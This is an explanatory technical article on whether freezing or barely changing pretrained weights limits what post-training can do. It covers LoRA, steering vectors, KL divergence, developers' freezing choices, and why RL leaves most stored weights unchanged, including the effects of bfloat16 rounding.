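# Does Preserving Pretrained Weights Limit What Post-Trained Models Can Do?

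## What it means to preserve pretrained weights

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Its weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. Developers set the weights in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a collection that can contain tens of trillions of tokens. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, work through maths problems or decline dangerous requests. Some post-training methods freeze the pretrained weights and train a small set of added weights. Others update every weight, but often only slightly. Overwriting the pretrained weights could destroy abilities that would be expensive to train again, but researchers disagree about whether preserving them limits what post-training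 can add.

### Weights, activations and training

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers called blocks. For each token, a block receives a vector h of a few thousand numbers. Much of the computation in a block consists of multiplying such vectors by weight matrices, sometimes adding a fixed vector called the bias (Wh + b). The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, which depend on the input text, while the weights stay the same. Each block has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running vector that passes to the next block.

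Pretraining adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the actual next token in the training text slightly more probable. The result is the base model. Lambert (2025) gives an example of its behavior in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about executive orders, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from that base, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not entirely sharp, since Lambert counts "mid-training", a late stretch of training on higher-quality text, as a post-training technique.

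Post-training mostly means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns from its own answers and a score for each. The score, or reward, may come from a correctness check or from a second model that has learned human preferences. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two objectives side by side. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Then training minimises, on average over prompts and answers:

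- SFT: −log π(y|x), with y taken from the example answers
- RL: −A(x,y) log π(y|x), with y sampled from the model itself

Here A is the advantage, an answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. A bad answer has a negative A, so RL lowers its probability, which SFT has no equivalent way of doing. RL also uses on-policy data, meaning text sampled from the model being trained, so it can only reinforce answers the model already gives sometimes, whereas SFT can train the model on an answer that the base model would almost never have written.

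### Frozen, barely moved, or close in behaviour

"Preserving the weights" can mean that training leaves them strictly alone. Full fine-tuning is the opposite case: every weight may change.

Preserving pretrained weights can also mean changing them only slightly. The weight update is the difference between a model's weights before and after a stage of training, and it can be small in several ways. Its entries can be tiny. Most of them can be exactly zero, which is measured by update sparsity, the share of stored weights that a stage of training leaves unchanged. The update can also have low rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts. These properties don't imply one another. For example, every row of a rank-1 update is a multiple of a single row, so the update responds to only one direction in its input, but it can still change every entry of the weight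 matrix by a large amount.

The loosest sense concerns behaviour: the model's outputs stay close to the base model's. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Suppose the base model splits 50/50 between "yes" and "no" and the tuned model splits 90/10. The KL divergence of the tuned model from the base is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two models gives 0.51. Papers use both directions (Shenfeld and colleagues put the base model first), so KL figures are hard to compare without knowing the direction. The figure also depends on the prompts, because a model can match its base on poetry and differ wildly on arithmetic.

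The distance between two models' weights can be a poor measure of how differently they behave. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP, by permuting the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next to match, produces a large measured weight change but leaves the function identical. RL recipes often train every weight while penalising divergence from a saved reference model, which constrains the outputs without directly limiting how far the weights move.

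A model that stays close to the original on either measure can also forget, meaning that it loses abilities it had before a stage of training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change did not consistently track forgetting, while KL divergence on the newly trained task tracked it fairly well, with a quadratic fit giving an R² of 0.71 in their language-model experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and some cases in which a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. KL therefore seems to be a useful warning sign, but it is a poor substitute for testing the old abilities directly.

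### What a frozen model can still become

The commonest way to train with frozen weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced largely to save memory and storage. Beside a frozen matrix W it places an adapter, the product of two thin trainable matrices:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the adapter's rank. The constant α scales the update. B starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the base model. Dividing by r keeps the size of the update from depending much on the rank. It also makes roughly the same learning rate suit every rank, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines.

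A rank-16 adapter for a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 weights, under 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Thinking Machines counted 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion weights.

For an input h, the small adapter changes the layer's output by (α/r)BAh. A reduces h to r numbers, and B turns those into a combination of r fixed directions. With rank 16, every correction the trained adapter can make therefore lies in a 16-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional space. This restriction comes from the rank, not from freezing W. With r = 4096, BA can be any 4096 × 4096 matrix, so W + BA can be too, and freezing W constrains nothing. The adapter would then have twice as many parameters as W, however, which removes the benefit of using a small adapter. Hu and colleagues made the same point about the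 whole model, noting that LoRA roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning when all weight matrices have full-rank adapters and the biases are also trained.

The finished model also need not contain the frozen weights. Since W and BA have the same shape, a developer can add them once and ship the sum, which runs exactly as fast as the original. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, and with trained A and B hardly any of these sums will be exactly zero. Merging therefore changes nearly all 16.8 million entries of W, even though only 131,072 numbers were trained, but low-precision storage may round away the smallest changes. Subtracting BA restores W, up to rounding. Someone who had only the base model and the merged one would see that almost every weight had changed, and only the low rank of the difference would suggest that W had been frozen during training. *A Unified Study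 of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes ReLoRA, which trains only an adapter at any given time but repeatedly merges it into the weights and starts a fresh one. The low-rank updates accumulate into a higher-rank one, and the finished model no longer contains the pretrained weights.

Activation steering changes a model's activations instead of its weights. The developer adds a steering vector v, multiplied by a strength m, to the activations at some layer. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to run the model on contrasting prompts (such as "Love" and "Hate"), take the difference between the activations, and add it during generation. Averaging the difference over many pairs of prompts gives a more robust vector. Developers can also train the vector as they would train weights.

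This sounds like a different kind of intervention from changing weights, and for a constant vector it isn't. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the steered layer as

Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv),

which is the same layer with a different bias. The identity carries over to a vector at the end of a whole block, provided that the vector is the same for every token and the MLP's output goes straight into the residual stream: it equals a change of bias in the MLP's last matrix multiplication. Many current models have no bias there, in which case the vector supplies one where the base model implicitly had zero. Steering that depends on the input, such as a trained function of h, is not a bias change.

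For a single 4096 × 4096 layer, the formulas of Xu and colleagues give these counts:

| Method | Trained numbers | Change to the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, with bias | 16,781,312 | ΔWh + Δb |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | (α/r)BAh |
| Constant steering vector | 4,096 | mv |

The vector is by far the most restricted of these, because it shifts every input by the same amount. Even so, it can greatly change a model's scores. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the original weights of Llama-3.1-8B and used RL to train one vector at the end of each layer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 1.08% to 70.36%, compared with 76.49% from training all the weights.

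*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified case in which weight changes and steering each reach functions that the other misses. Let a block compute x + W₂F(x), where x is its input and F(x) the hidden features of its MLP. Training W₂ alone can reweight the features but leaves the x term fixed. Freezing W₂ and applying a trained linear map to the block's output changes x and the features together, and can't easily treat them separately. Full fine-tuning of a deep network can change many more weights than W₂, so this doesn't prove that steering can beat it, but it does show that knowing which weights are frozen reveals little about how different the resulting function can be.

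### Capability and the tendency to show it

The jump from 1% to 70% may reflect both better problem-solving and learning to format answers as the experiment required. An answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a box using mathematical markup, so a base model that solved a problem but wrote the answer in plain text scored zero. We can't tell from the accuracy figures alone how much of the gain came from each.

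A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, while the tendency to show it is how often the model does it in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues make a related distinction between preference, the inclination towards some concept, and utility, the competence to produce a valid answer regardless of that preference. If a model asked for a restaurant review writes a coherent negative one, it has high utility and a negative preference. If it writes incoherent text, it has low utility. In their experiments, stronger interventions raised preference and eventually lowered utility. The curves had similar shapes for steering vectors and LoRA, which leave the pretrained weights frozen, and for direct updates to one weight matrix, so freezing the weights did not prevent the loss of utility.

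For tasks with checkable answers, the usual tool is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Two models can both average 2% on a benchmark but have very different pass@64 scores. A model that solves every problem 2% of the time has a pass@64 of about 73%, while a model that solves 2% of the problems every time and the rest never has a pass@64 of 2%. If post-training raises the first model's single-try success rate to 70%, it has mostly made rare successes common. To reach 70%, the second model would have to solve problems that the base model never solved.

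Pass@64 can overstate or understate what a model can do. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing gives a pass@64 of nearly 100%. And failing all 64 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1% success rate on that problem would fail all 64 about 94% of the time.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that preserving pretrained weights does or doesn't limit a model, they may have any of these in mind:

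- Freezing limits what the model can learn. If so, full fine-tuning should beat adapters and steering vectors on the same data, and the gap should grow once the data hold more than the small addition can store.
- Changing the weights destroys what the model had learned. If so, abilities that the new training does not exercise should decline, and methods that hold the weights in place should protect them.
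- The training data or the reward sets the limit, whichever weights are free. If so, frozen and free training should end up at about the same level, and better examples or a more informative reward should raise both.

All of these could be true in different settings, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. If an adapter matches full fine-tuning on some task, that is evidence that freezing the weights doesn't hurt performance on that task. It doesn't show that the base model already had the skill, because both methods may have learned it from the data. Lambert calls the contrary view, that post-training only extracts potential already in the base model, the "elicitation" interpretation. He finds it useful for light post-training and expects it to fit less well as developers use more compute for post-training. He estimates that RL used only about 5% of the total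 compute for DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, so results from models of that generation may not apply to models with heavier post-training.

Even if training with frozen weights and full fine-tuning perform equally well, pretraining could still be limiting both, because both start from the pretrained weights. If pretraining has reduced a model's plasticity, its ability to learn new things when trained further, the loss affects both methods and comparing them will not reveal it. Detecting it requires an experiment that varies the pretraining and keeps the later training the same.

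## Why developers freeze the pretrained weights, and when they do not

Large developers usually train all the weights in their main SFT and RL stages, even though adapters, which leave the pretrained weights frozen, are common. Freezing is more typical when outside users customise a model, when features run on phones, and when developers add image input to a text model.

Few published reports state which weights were updated in post-training, but *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple updated every parameter of its models during RL, including those of the vision encoder, which processes images. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more complex pipeline for two open models of 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as maths or coding, using SFT and then RL. It then trains a single model to imitate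 the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes text and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. During post-training, DeepSeek also trains the models' expert weights (MLPs of which only a few run for each token) to tolerate rounding to 4 bits, which would make little sense if those weights were frozen.

The case for freezing the pretrained weights is strongest for a developer's customers, most of whom don't have machines with enough memory to train the whole model. A developer that has just pretrained a model already has such machines.

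### What freezing saves

The largest saving is in memory. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, one of the weight's gradients and one of their squares. In a common set-up, a trained weight takes 2 bytes for the 16-bit value used in computation, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two averages, or 16 bytes in all. A frozen weight takes only the 2 bytes for the value used in computation.

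Thinking Machines counted 0.70 billion parameters in a rank-256 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, so a rank-32 adapter has about 88 million. For a model with 8 billion weights, that gives:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, at 2 bytes | none | 16 GB |
| Trained weights, at 16 bytes | 128 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Total, before activations | 128 GB | 17.4 GB |

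An Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. LoRA training therefore fits on one H100 with room for the activations, while full fine-tuning needs at least two, or a way to move data off the GPU. Running the model without training it takes 16 GB for the weights, so anyone who can run it has nearly enough memory to train an adapter.

The saving in computation is smaller. Training runs each batch forward through the model, then calculates how the loss depends on the activations and how it depends on the weights. These three steps take about the same amount of compute, and freezing removes most of the third. This is consistent with the figure of about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, which Hugging Face's documentation attributes to Thinking Machines. In RL the overall saving is likely to be smaller still, because the model also has to generate the answers it learns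 from, and freezing does not reduce the compute needed for that. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models, found that generating answers dominated both the time and the energy of RL.

Adapters also reduce the resources needed to serve many versions of a model. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take 1.6 TB at 16 bits per weight, while one shared copy with a hundred rank-32 adapters takes about 34 GB. A server can also process requests for different adapters in the same batch, because they all use the same large matrices. This only works if the adapters stay separate, because each merged model would need its own full copy of the weights.

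Keeping the adapter separate makes the change easy to reverse, since unloading it restores the original model exactly. A developer who has fully fine-tuned a model can also go back by keeping a 16 GB copy of the old weights, so the adapter mostly saves time and storage.

Small datasets are another reason to freeze the pretrained weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* documents Tinker, a customisation service that offers LoRA, with a default rank of 32, instead of full fine-tuning. For supervised training, it gives a very rough rule that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the example answers. By that rule, the 88-million-parameter adapter above has room for 176,000 answers of 500 tokens each. A company with a few thousand examples of how it wants emails answered has far fewer than that, and so has little reason to pay for training the other 8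 billion weights.

### Apple's adapters

Apple's features run on adapters over a shared on-device model of about 3 billion parameters. Apple trains these adapters after putting the shared model through SFT and RL, so they don't strictly preserve the pretrained weights. Apple found that better general post-training improved all the features, so it had good reason to keep changing the shared weights.

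It then compresses the model to 2 bits per weight, retraining the weights to reduce the errors that rounding causes. With the compressed weights frozen, it trains more LoRA adapters, which recover some of the lost quality. Even so, the on-device model's score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 85.1 to 82.3 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The server model, which was compressed less, lost 0.8 points on MMLU and gained 1.1 on IFEval. These scores reflect the effects of both compression and the adapters, so they don't show how much the adapters recovered.

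Apple gave app developers a toolkit for training their own rank-32 adapters, intended for cases where the model had to learn entirely new skills. But each adapter works with only one version of the model. On its toolkit page, Apple tells developers who want to support several versions of the operating system to train an adapter for each version of the toolkit. According to *Heirloom* (2026), the on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. A company can retrain its own adapter on a server each time, but it can't do this for an adapter that has learned one person's habits from private data on their phone. For that case, *Heirloom* proposes training a new adapter to imitate the old personalised model.

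Apple now seems to be abandoning the toolkit. According to a June 2026 reply in the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, Apple would stop supporting adapters starting with version 27 of its operating systems. A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, calls the toolkit deprecated and points developers to a different framework. Neither reply gives a reason.

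It is less clear whether Apple's own text features still use adapters. In its overview of the models it announced in June 2026, Apple describes SFT followed by several stages of RL, and mentions adapters only for image editing. The most powerful of the new on-device models specialises in another way. It keeps 20 billion parameters in flash storage and uses the prompt to choose which 1 to 4 billion to load into working memory.

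### Adding images without losing text

Customers mostly freeze weights to save money, but Meta froze the weights of its Llama 3.1 text models to keep all their text abilities when it added image input. According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta connected an image encoder to the language model through new cross-attention layers, which carry information about the image into the text computation. It trained the encoder and the new layers on pairs of images and text, but deliberately left the language model's weights unchanged to give developers a drop-in replacement for Llama 3.1.

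Without an image, the new layers add nothing, so a text prompt can go through the same computation as before. This is a stronger guarantee than any benchmark result, but it covers only prompts without images. When there is an image, the new layers change the activations, and the frozen weights may produce quite different text. Meta says it froze the weights during this adapter training but doesn't say whether it did so during the later rounds of SFT and preference training, although a drop-in replacement would seem to require them to stay frozen.

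In 2025, Apple added images to its language models without relying on a freeze, by continuing to pretrain them on a mixture of 60% high-quality text, with the rest made up of image captions and other material containing images. The stated goal was to improve visual understanding while avoiding regressions on text. This stage used 1.3 trillion tokens for the on-device model, of which roughly 780 billion were text, based on the stated share. Meta's method needs no text data to avoid such regressions, but Apple's lets the language weights adapt to images. Meta's next generation, Llama 4, also abandoned the frozen design and learned from text and images together during pretraining.

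We can't tell from these releases which approach produces the better vision model. The companies used different data, architectures and model sizes, and Meta's announcement doesn't compare Llama 3.2 with a version whose language weights were free to change.

### Small steps in full training

Training every weight doesn't have to mean moving every weight far. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and in RL it is usually tiny. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, according to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, post-trained models from the same family at these rates:

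| Stage | Learning rate | Share of pretraining peak |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1/4 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1/300 |
| RL | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1/300 |

DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) found that the institute's published RL commands for OLMo 2, the previous generation, set a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, although the experiment names gave 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷.

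Under Adam, a step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. The RL run in *WildTrace* had 450 steps with four minibatches each. If every minibatch produced one update, a weight could move by about 0.0018 in total, and only if all 1,800 updates moved it in the same direction. SFT used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than the 3 × 10⁻⁵ at which the main pretraining schedule ended. The claim that post-training barely changes the weights is therefore much safer for RL than for SFT.

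Developers probably use low learning rates in RL more for stability than to preserve the weights. The model learns from its own answers, so an update that damages the model also damages the next batch of training data. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates at each post-training stage because they thought the theory was too undeveloped to predict the best one. They still lost at least a day of a roughly five-day RL run to instability.

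Clipping is another safeguard. RL compares the probability the updated model gives each token with the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. *WildTrace* used clipping thresholds of 0.2 and 0.272, so training stops encouraging a token once its probability has risen by 27.2%, and stops discouraging it once the probability has fallen by 20%. A token with a 10% probability could therefore rise to about 12.7%. But the updated model writes the next batch of answers, so the token could then rise from 12.7% to about 16.2%. Clipping limits how fast the model changes, but a long run can still take it far from where it started.

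A KL penalty limits the total drift in the model's outputs because its reference model stays fixed. DPO has a similar constraint built in, and its coefficient β controls the strength (*WildTrace* set β to 5). The reference is usually the model at the start of the stage. For DPO, that model has normally been through SFT already, so the constraint keeps the model near its SFT version, however far that is from the base model. DeepSeek-V4's distillation stage also minimises a KL divergence, but the targets are the specialists, so the KL term pulls the model towards what they learned in post-training.

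### How much of the compute goes to post-training

How far small training steps can move a model also depends on how many steps there are. *mSFT* (2026) estimated that post-training used between 0.3% and 0.5% of all training computation for OLMo 2, depending on model size, and that SFT accounted for about 3% of that share. Lambert estimated that RL used about 5% of training computation for DeepSeek-R1, roughly ten times OLMo 2's share for all post-training.

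Post-training's share appears larger for Olmo 3, though the available figures are in GPU time. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train, with 47 spent on pretraining (including mid-training and training on long documents) and 9 on post-training. Their breakdown implies that pretraining used about 43,000 GPU-days. After the initial release, they continued the best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 4,700 GPU-days. That extension alone used around 11% as much GPU time as producing the base model.

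GPUs do less arithmetic per hour when generating text than when training on it, so GPU time is an imperfect measure of computation. Post-training's share of the total also depends on what counts as post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that generating synthetic data and filtering prompts for Olmo 3's post-training took about 4.9 million GPU-hours, compared with roughly one million to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model. The ratio is only a loose guide because the data generation ran on different chips and served the whole model family, but excluding that work could badly understate post-training's share.

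### Why practice can't establish a capability limit

Developers' choices are good evidence about how much money and work each approach takes. Tinker's customers avoid paying for optimiser memory they don't need, and app developers on Apple's platform had to retrain their adapters when the model changed.

A capability limit is much harder to infer from the same choices. A laboratory with a pretraining cluster would have little reason to use adapters for its main RL run even if they worked as well. A company with 3,000 examples might sensibly choose an adapter even if full fine-tuning would do better with 3 million. Apple may have dropped its toolkit because adapters performed badly, because too few developers used them, or because retraining them was a nuisance.

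A developer's own comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning can also mislead. Thinking Machines Lab warns that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and that people who reuse their full fine-tuning rate often conclude that LoRA works poorly. Developers can attribute a gap in ability to the frozen weights only if they start both methods from the same model, train them on the same data and tune the learning rate separately for each.

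## How far post-training moves the weights of released models

When a developer releases a model's weights from before and after a training stage, anyone can subtract one set from the other. In these comparisons, RL usually leaves a large share of the stored weights exactly unchanged, while SFT changes most of them. However, much of this difference comes from rounding, and the share of unchanged weights is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

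### Counting the unchanged weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from seven training methods, including DPO, which they count as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL for more than 8,000 steps directly from a base model, and 86.0% of its weights were unchanged, so the pattern isn't limited to short runs or to models already trained with SFT.

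The paper treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and some of the results depend heavily on that choice. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the share of unchanged weights fell from 96.0% to 71.8% in the most extreme model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in a maths model. Even at the looser tolerance, one model in the appendix had only 53.2% of its weights unchanged, which is outside the headline range.

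A fixed tolerance suits bfloat16 badly. This is the 16-bit format that most of these models use, and the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values grows with the size of the number. For weights smaller than about 0.002, the gap is below 0.00001, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead allowed a difference of 0.1% of the larger weight. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than that, so only identical stored values pass. On a newer set of models, they found that RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. These are some of their results (Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models):

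| Model before the stage | Stage | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, maths and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | RL, maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL, maths | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, maths | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long RL run, mixed tasks | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL, maths | 91.7% |

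Each percentage is relative to the model at the start of that stage, which is often not the base model. In the first two rows, SFT changed 99.4% of the pretrained weights, and RL then left 69.5% of the SFT model's weights unchanged. So almost none of the finished model's weights have their pretrained values. High update sparsity after RL shows that most pretrained weights were unchanged only if RL started from the base model, as it did for Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

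Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text the model was already likely to produce. When they used SFT to train a maths model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar answers, without SFT on the same data first, left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without). The explanation is plausible because a model needs little adjustment to make its own answers slightly more likely. But several of the models compared came from other groups' training runs, and the learning rate can also strongly affect sparsity.

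### Training only the weights that change

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the unchanged weights mattered. They identified every weight that had changed in a finished run, then repeated the training from the same starting model with the same data and settings, but updated only those weights. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps.

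The restricted DPO run averaged 41.9% on five tests, compared with 40.3% for full training. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and full training scored 69.8%. Sampling error on a test of that size is about two points, so it is safer to conclude that the restricted runs matched full training than that they beat it.

The two versions also ended up with similar weights. For DPO, 94.0% of weights agreed to within 0.00001, and all agreed to within 0.0001. The second threshold is fairly loose. At the learning rate used, 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight would typically need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001, so many weights in the starting model, before DPO, might already be that close to their trained values.

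The experiment is good evidence that updating most of the weights was unnecessary in these runs. It doesn't show how to choose which weights to freeze beforehand, because identifying them required a full run first.

The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices, and different runs tended to change the same ones. When two runs differed only in random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues found a similar overlap among five RL runs that started from one model but used different data and methods, and the changes formed stripes along rows or columns. The chance baselines assume that every weight in a matrix is equally likely to change. Small weights change more easily in bfloat16, because the gaps between representable values are narrower around them, so some extra overlap would occur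 even if RL's updates were the same size for every weight before rounding.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates were sparse but had at least 99% of the maximum possible rank. A small LoRA adapter can't reproduce such an update exactly. But rank counts every independent direction, no matter how weak. A 4096 × 4096 diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank, although 99.98% of its entries are zero. Rounding can also turn a low-rank update into a high-rank one by removing some entries and enlarging others. The near-full rank therefore doesn't show that RL needed thousands of directions to learn the task.

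### How rounding hides small steps

During training, the model computes with bfloat16 weights, while updates accumulate in a 32-bit master copy. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If a weight sits exactly on one of these values and an update moves its master copy by 0.000001, the nearest bfloat16 value is still the old one, so the bfloat16 weight doesn't change. The master copy keeps the update, however, and after about sixty such updates in the same direction it passes the halfway point to the next value, and the bfloat16 weight jumps by 0.00012. Without the master copy, each of these updates would be rounded away and the weight would never move.

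Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured this effect in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, training five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths. About 99% of the stored weights stayed the same at each step, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. A step must generally exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value immediately. At their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical step is that large only for weights smaller than about 0.00077, and 95% to 98% of the weights in these models were larger.

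This result makes it unlikely that sparsity comes from most weights receiving no gradient, as Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested. The number format can have a huge effect on its own. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at the weights of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after individual updates during RL and counted the changes in several formats:

| Format | Weights changed |
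|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |

FP16 values are more closely spaced than bfloat16 values over the range where most weights lie, so more of the changes show up in FP16. Both studies were about reducing the data that a training cluster sends to the machines that generate answers, and for that purpose it only matters which stored values have changed.

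Rounding at each step can't fully explain why weights remain unchanged at the end of a run. A thousand updates of 0.000001 in the same direction would move a weight by 0.001, or about eight times the gap between adjacent stored values near 0.02. If the directions were random, the updates would typically move it by only about 0.00003 (the step size times the square root of 1,000), roughly half of what is needed to change the stored value. So the weights that stay the same are probably those whose RL updates are small or inconsistent in direction. Zhu and colleagues also argue that rounding amplifies an existing pattern rather than creating it.

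Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity in the weight updates. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 32-bit training had a similar effect but did not improve performance on the task. The learning-rate result casts doubt on comparisons of RL with SFT that don't match the learning rate. In the *WildTrace* recipe, the SFT rate was 80 times the RL rate, so a single SFT step can change a stored weight of about 0.02, whereas an RL step would have to be repeated dozens of times. RL developers can't simply use the higher rate, because RL became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments.

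### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues propose that three "gates" determine which weights visibly change during RL: a limit on KL divergence, the geometry of the pretrained weights, and numerical precision.

The KL gate limits the size of each update. RL reweights answers that the model already gives, so a single update changes its output probabilities only slightly, even without an explicit KL penalty. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the outputs are to changes in each direction. If the divergence is at most K, and μ is the lowest sensitivity among the directions that the update uses, then approximately

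‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ).

Cutting the permitted divergence to a quarter therefore halves the largest permitted weight change. The bound is loose if moving the weights in some directions barely changes the outputs, because μ is then tiny. It also applies to one update, not to the whole run. In a run without a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model kept rising.

The geometry gate describes where these small updates go. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices, each with a strength called its singular value, and the strongest ones define the matrix's principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that changes along these directions affect a pretrained model's outputs especially strongly, so updates with a limited KL divergence mostly follow other directions.

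In one study, RL left the singular values of a Qwen3-8B model nearly the same and barely rotated its principal directions, while SFT changed both much more. But any sufficiently small update would leave both nearly unchanged. By a standard theorem, the sine of the angle by which the top k directions rotate is at most ‖ΔW‖/γ, where γ is the gap between the kth singular value and the next one. The stable singular values are therefore good evidence that RL's updates were small, but weaker evidence that the updates avoided the principal directions.

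Finally, the precision gate is the rounding described above. It hides the remaining small updates wherever they don't add up to a visible change.

Zhu and colleagues used "principal weights" as a stand-in for the weights that most affect a large reasoning model's outputs, because measuring that sensitivity directly would take too much compute. To find them, they rebuilt each weight matrix from its strongest directions and selected the positions with the largest entries. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. Rounding alone could produce both results, since principal weights tend to be large and the gaps between representable values are wider around large weights.

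### Rotating the weights and freezing half of them

Two experiments test the geometry gate more directly, by intervening before RL starts.

In the first experiment, Zhu and colleagues rewrote part of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In an attention layer, one matrix produces the values that move between tokens and another processes the result. In two layers, they multiplied the first matrix by a rotation and adjusted the second to cancel it. In one of those layers, they also reordered the attention heads, which process information in parallel. They then trained the model with RL and compared the positions of the weights that training changed with those from a run on the unaltered model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

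So which of a layer's weights RL changes depends on how the weights represent the layer's function, not only on the function itself. Zhu and colleagues consider this strong causal evidence for the geometry gate. The evidence seems weaker for the claim about principal directions, because a rotation leaves the singular values intact and only expresses the directions in new coordinates. A rotation also makes some individual weights larger and others smaller, so rounding hides different updates.

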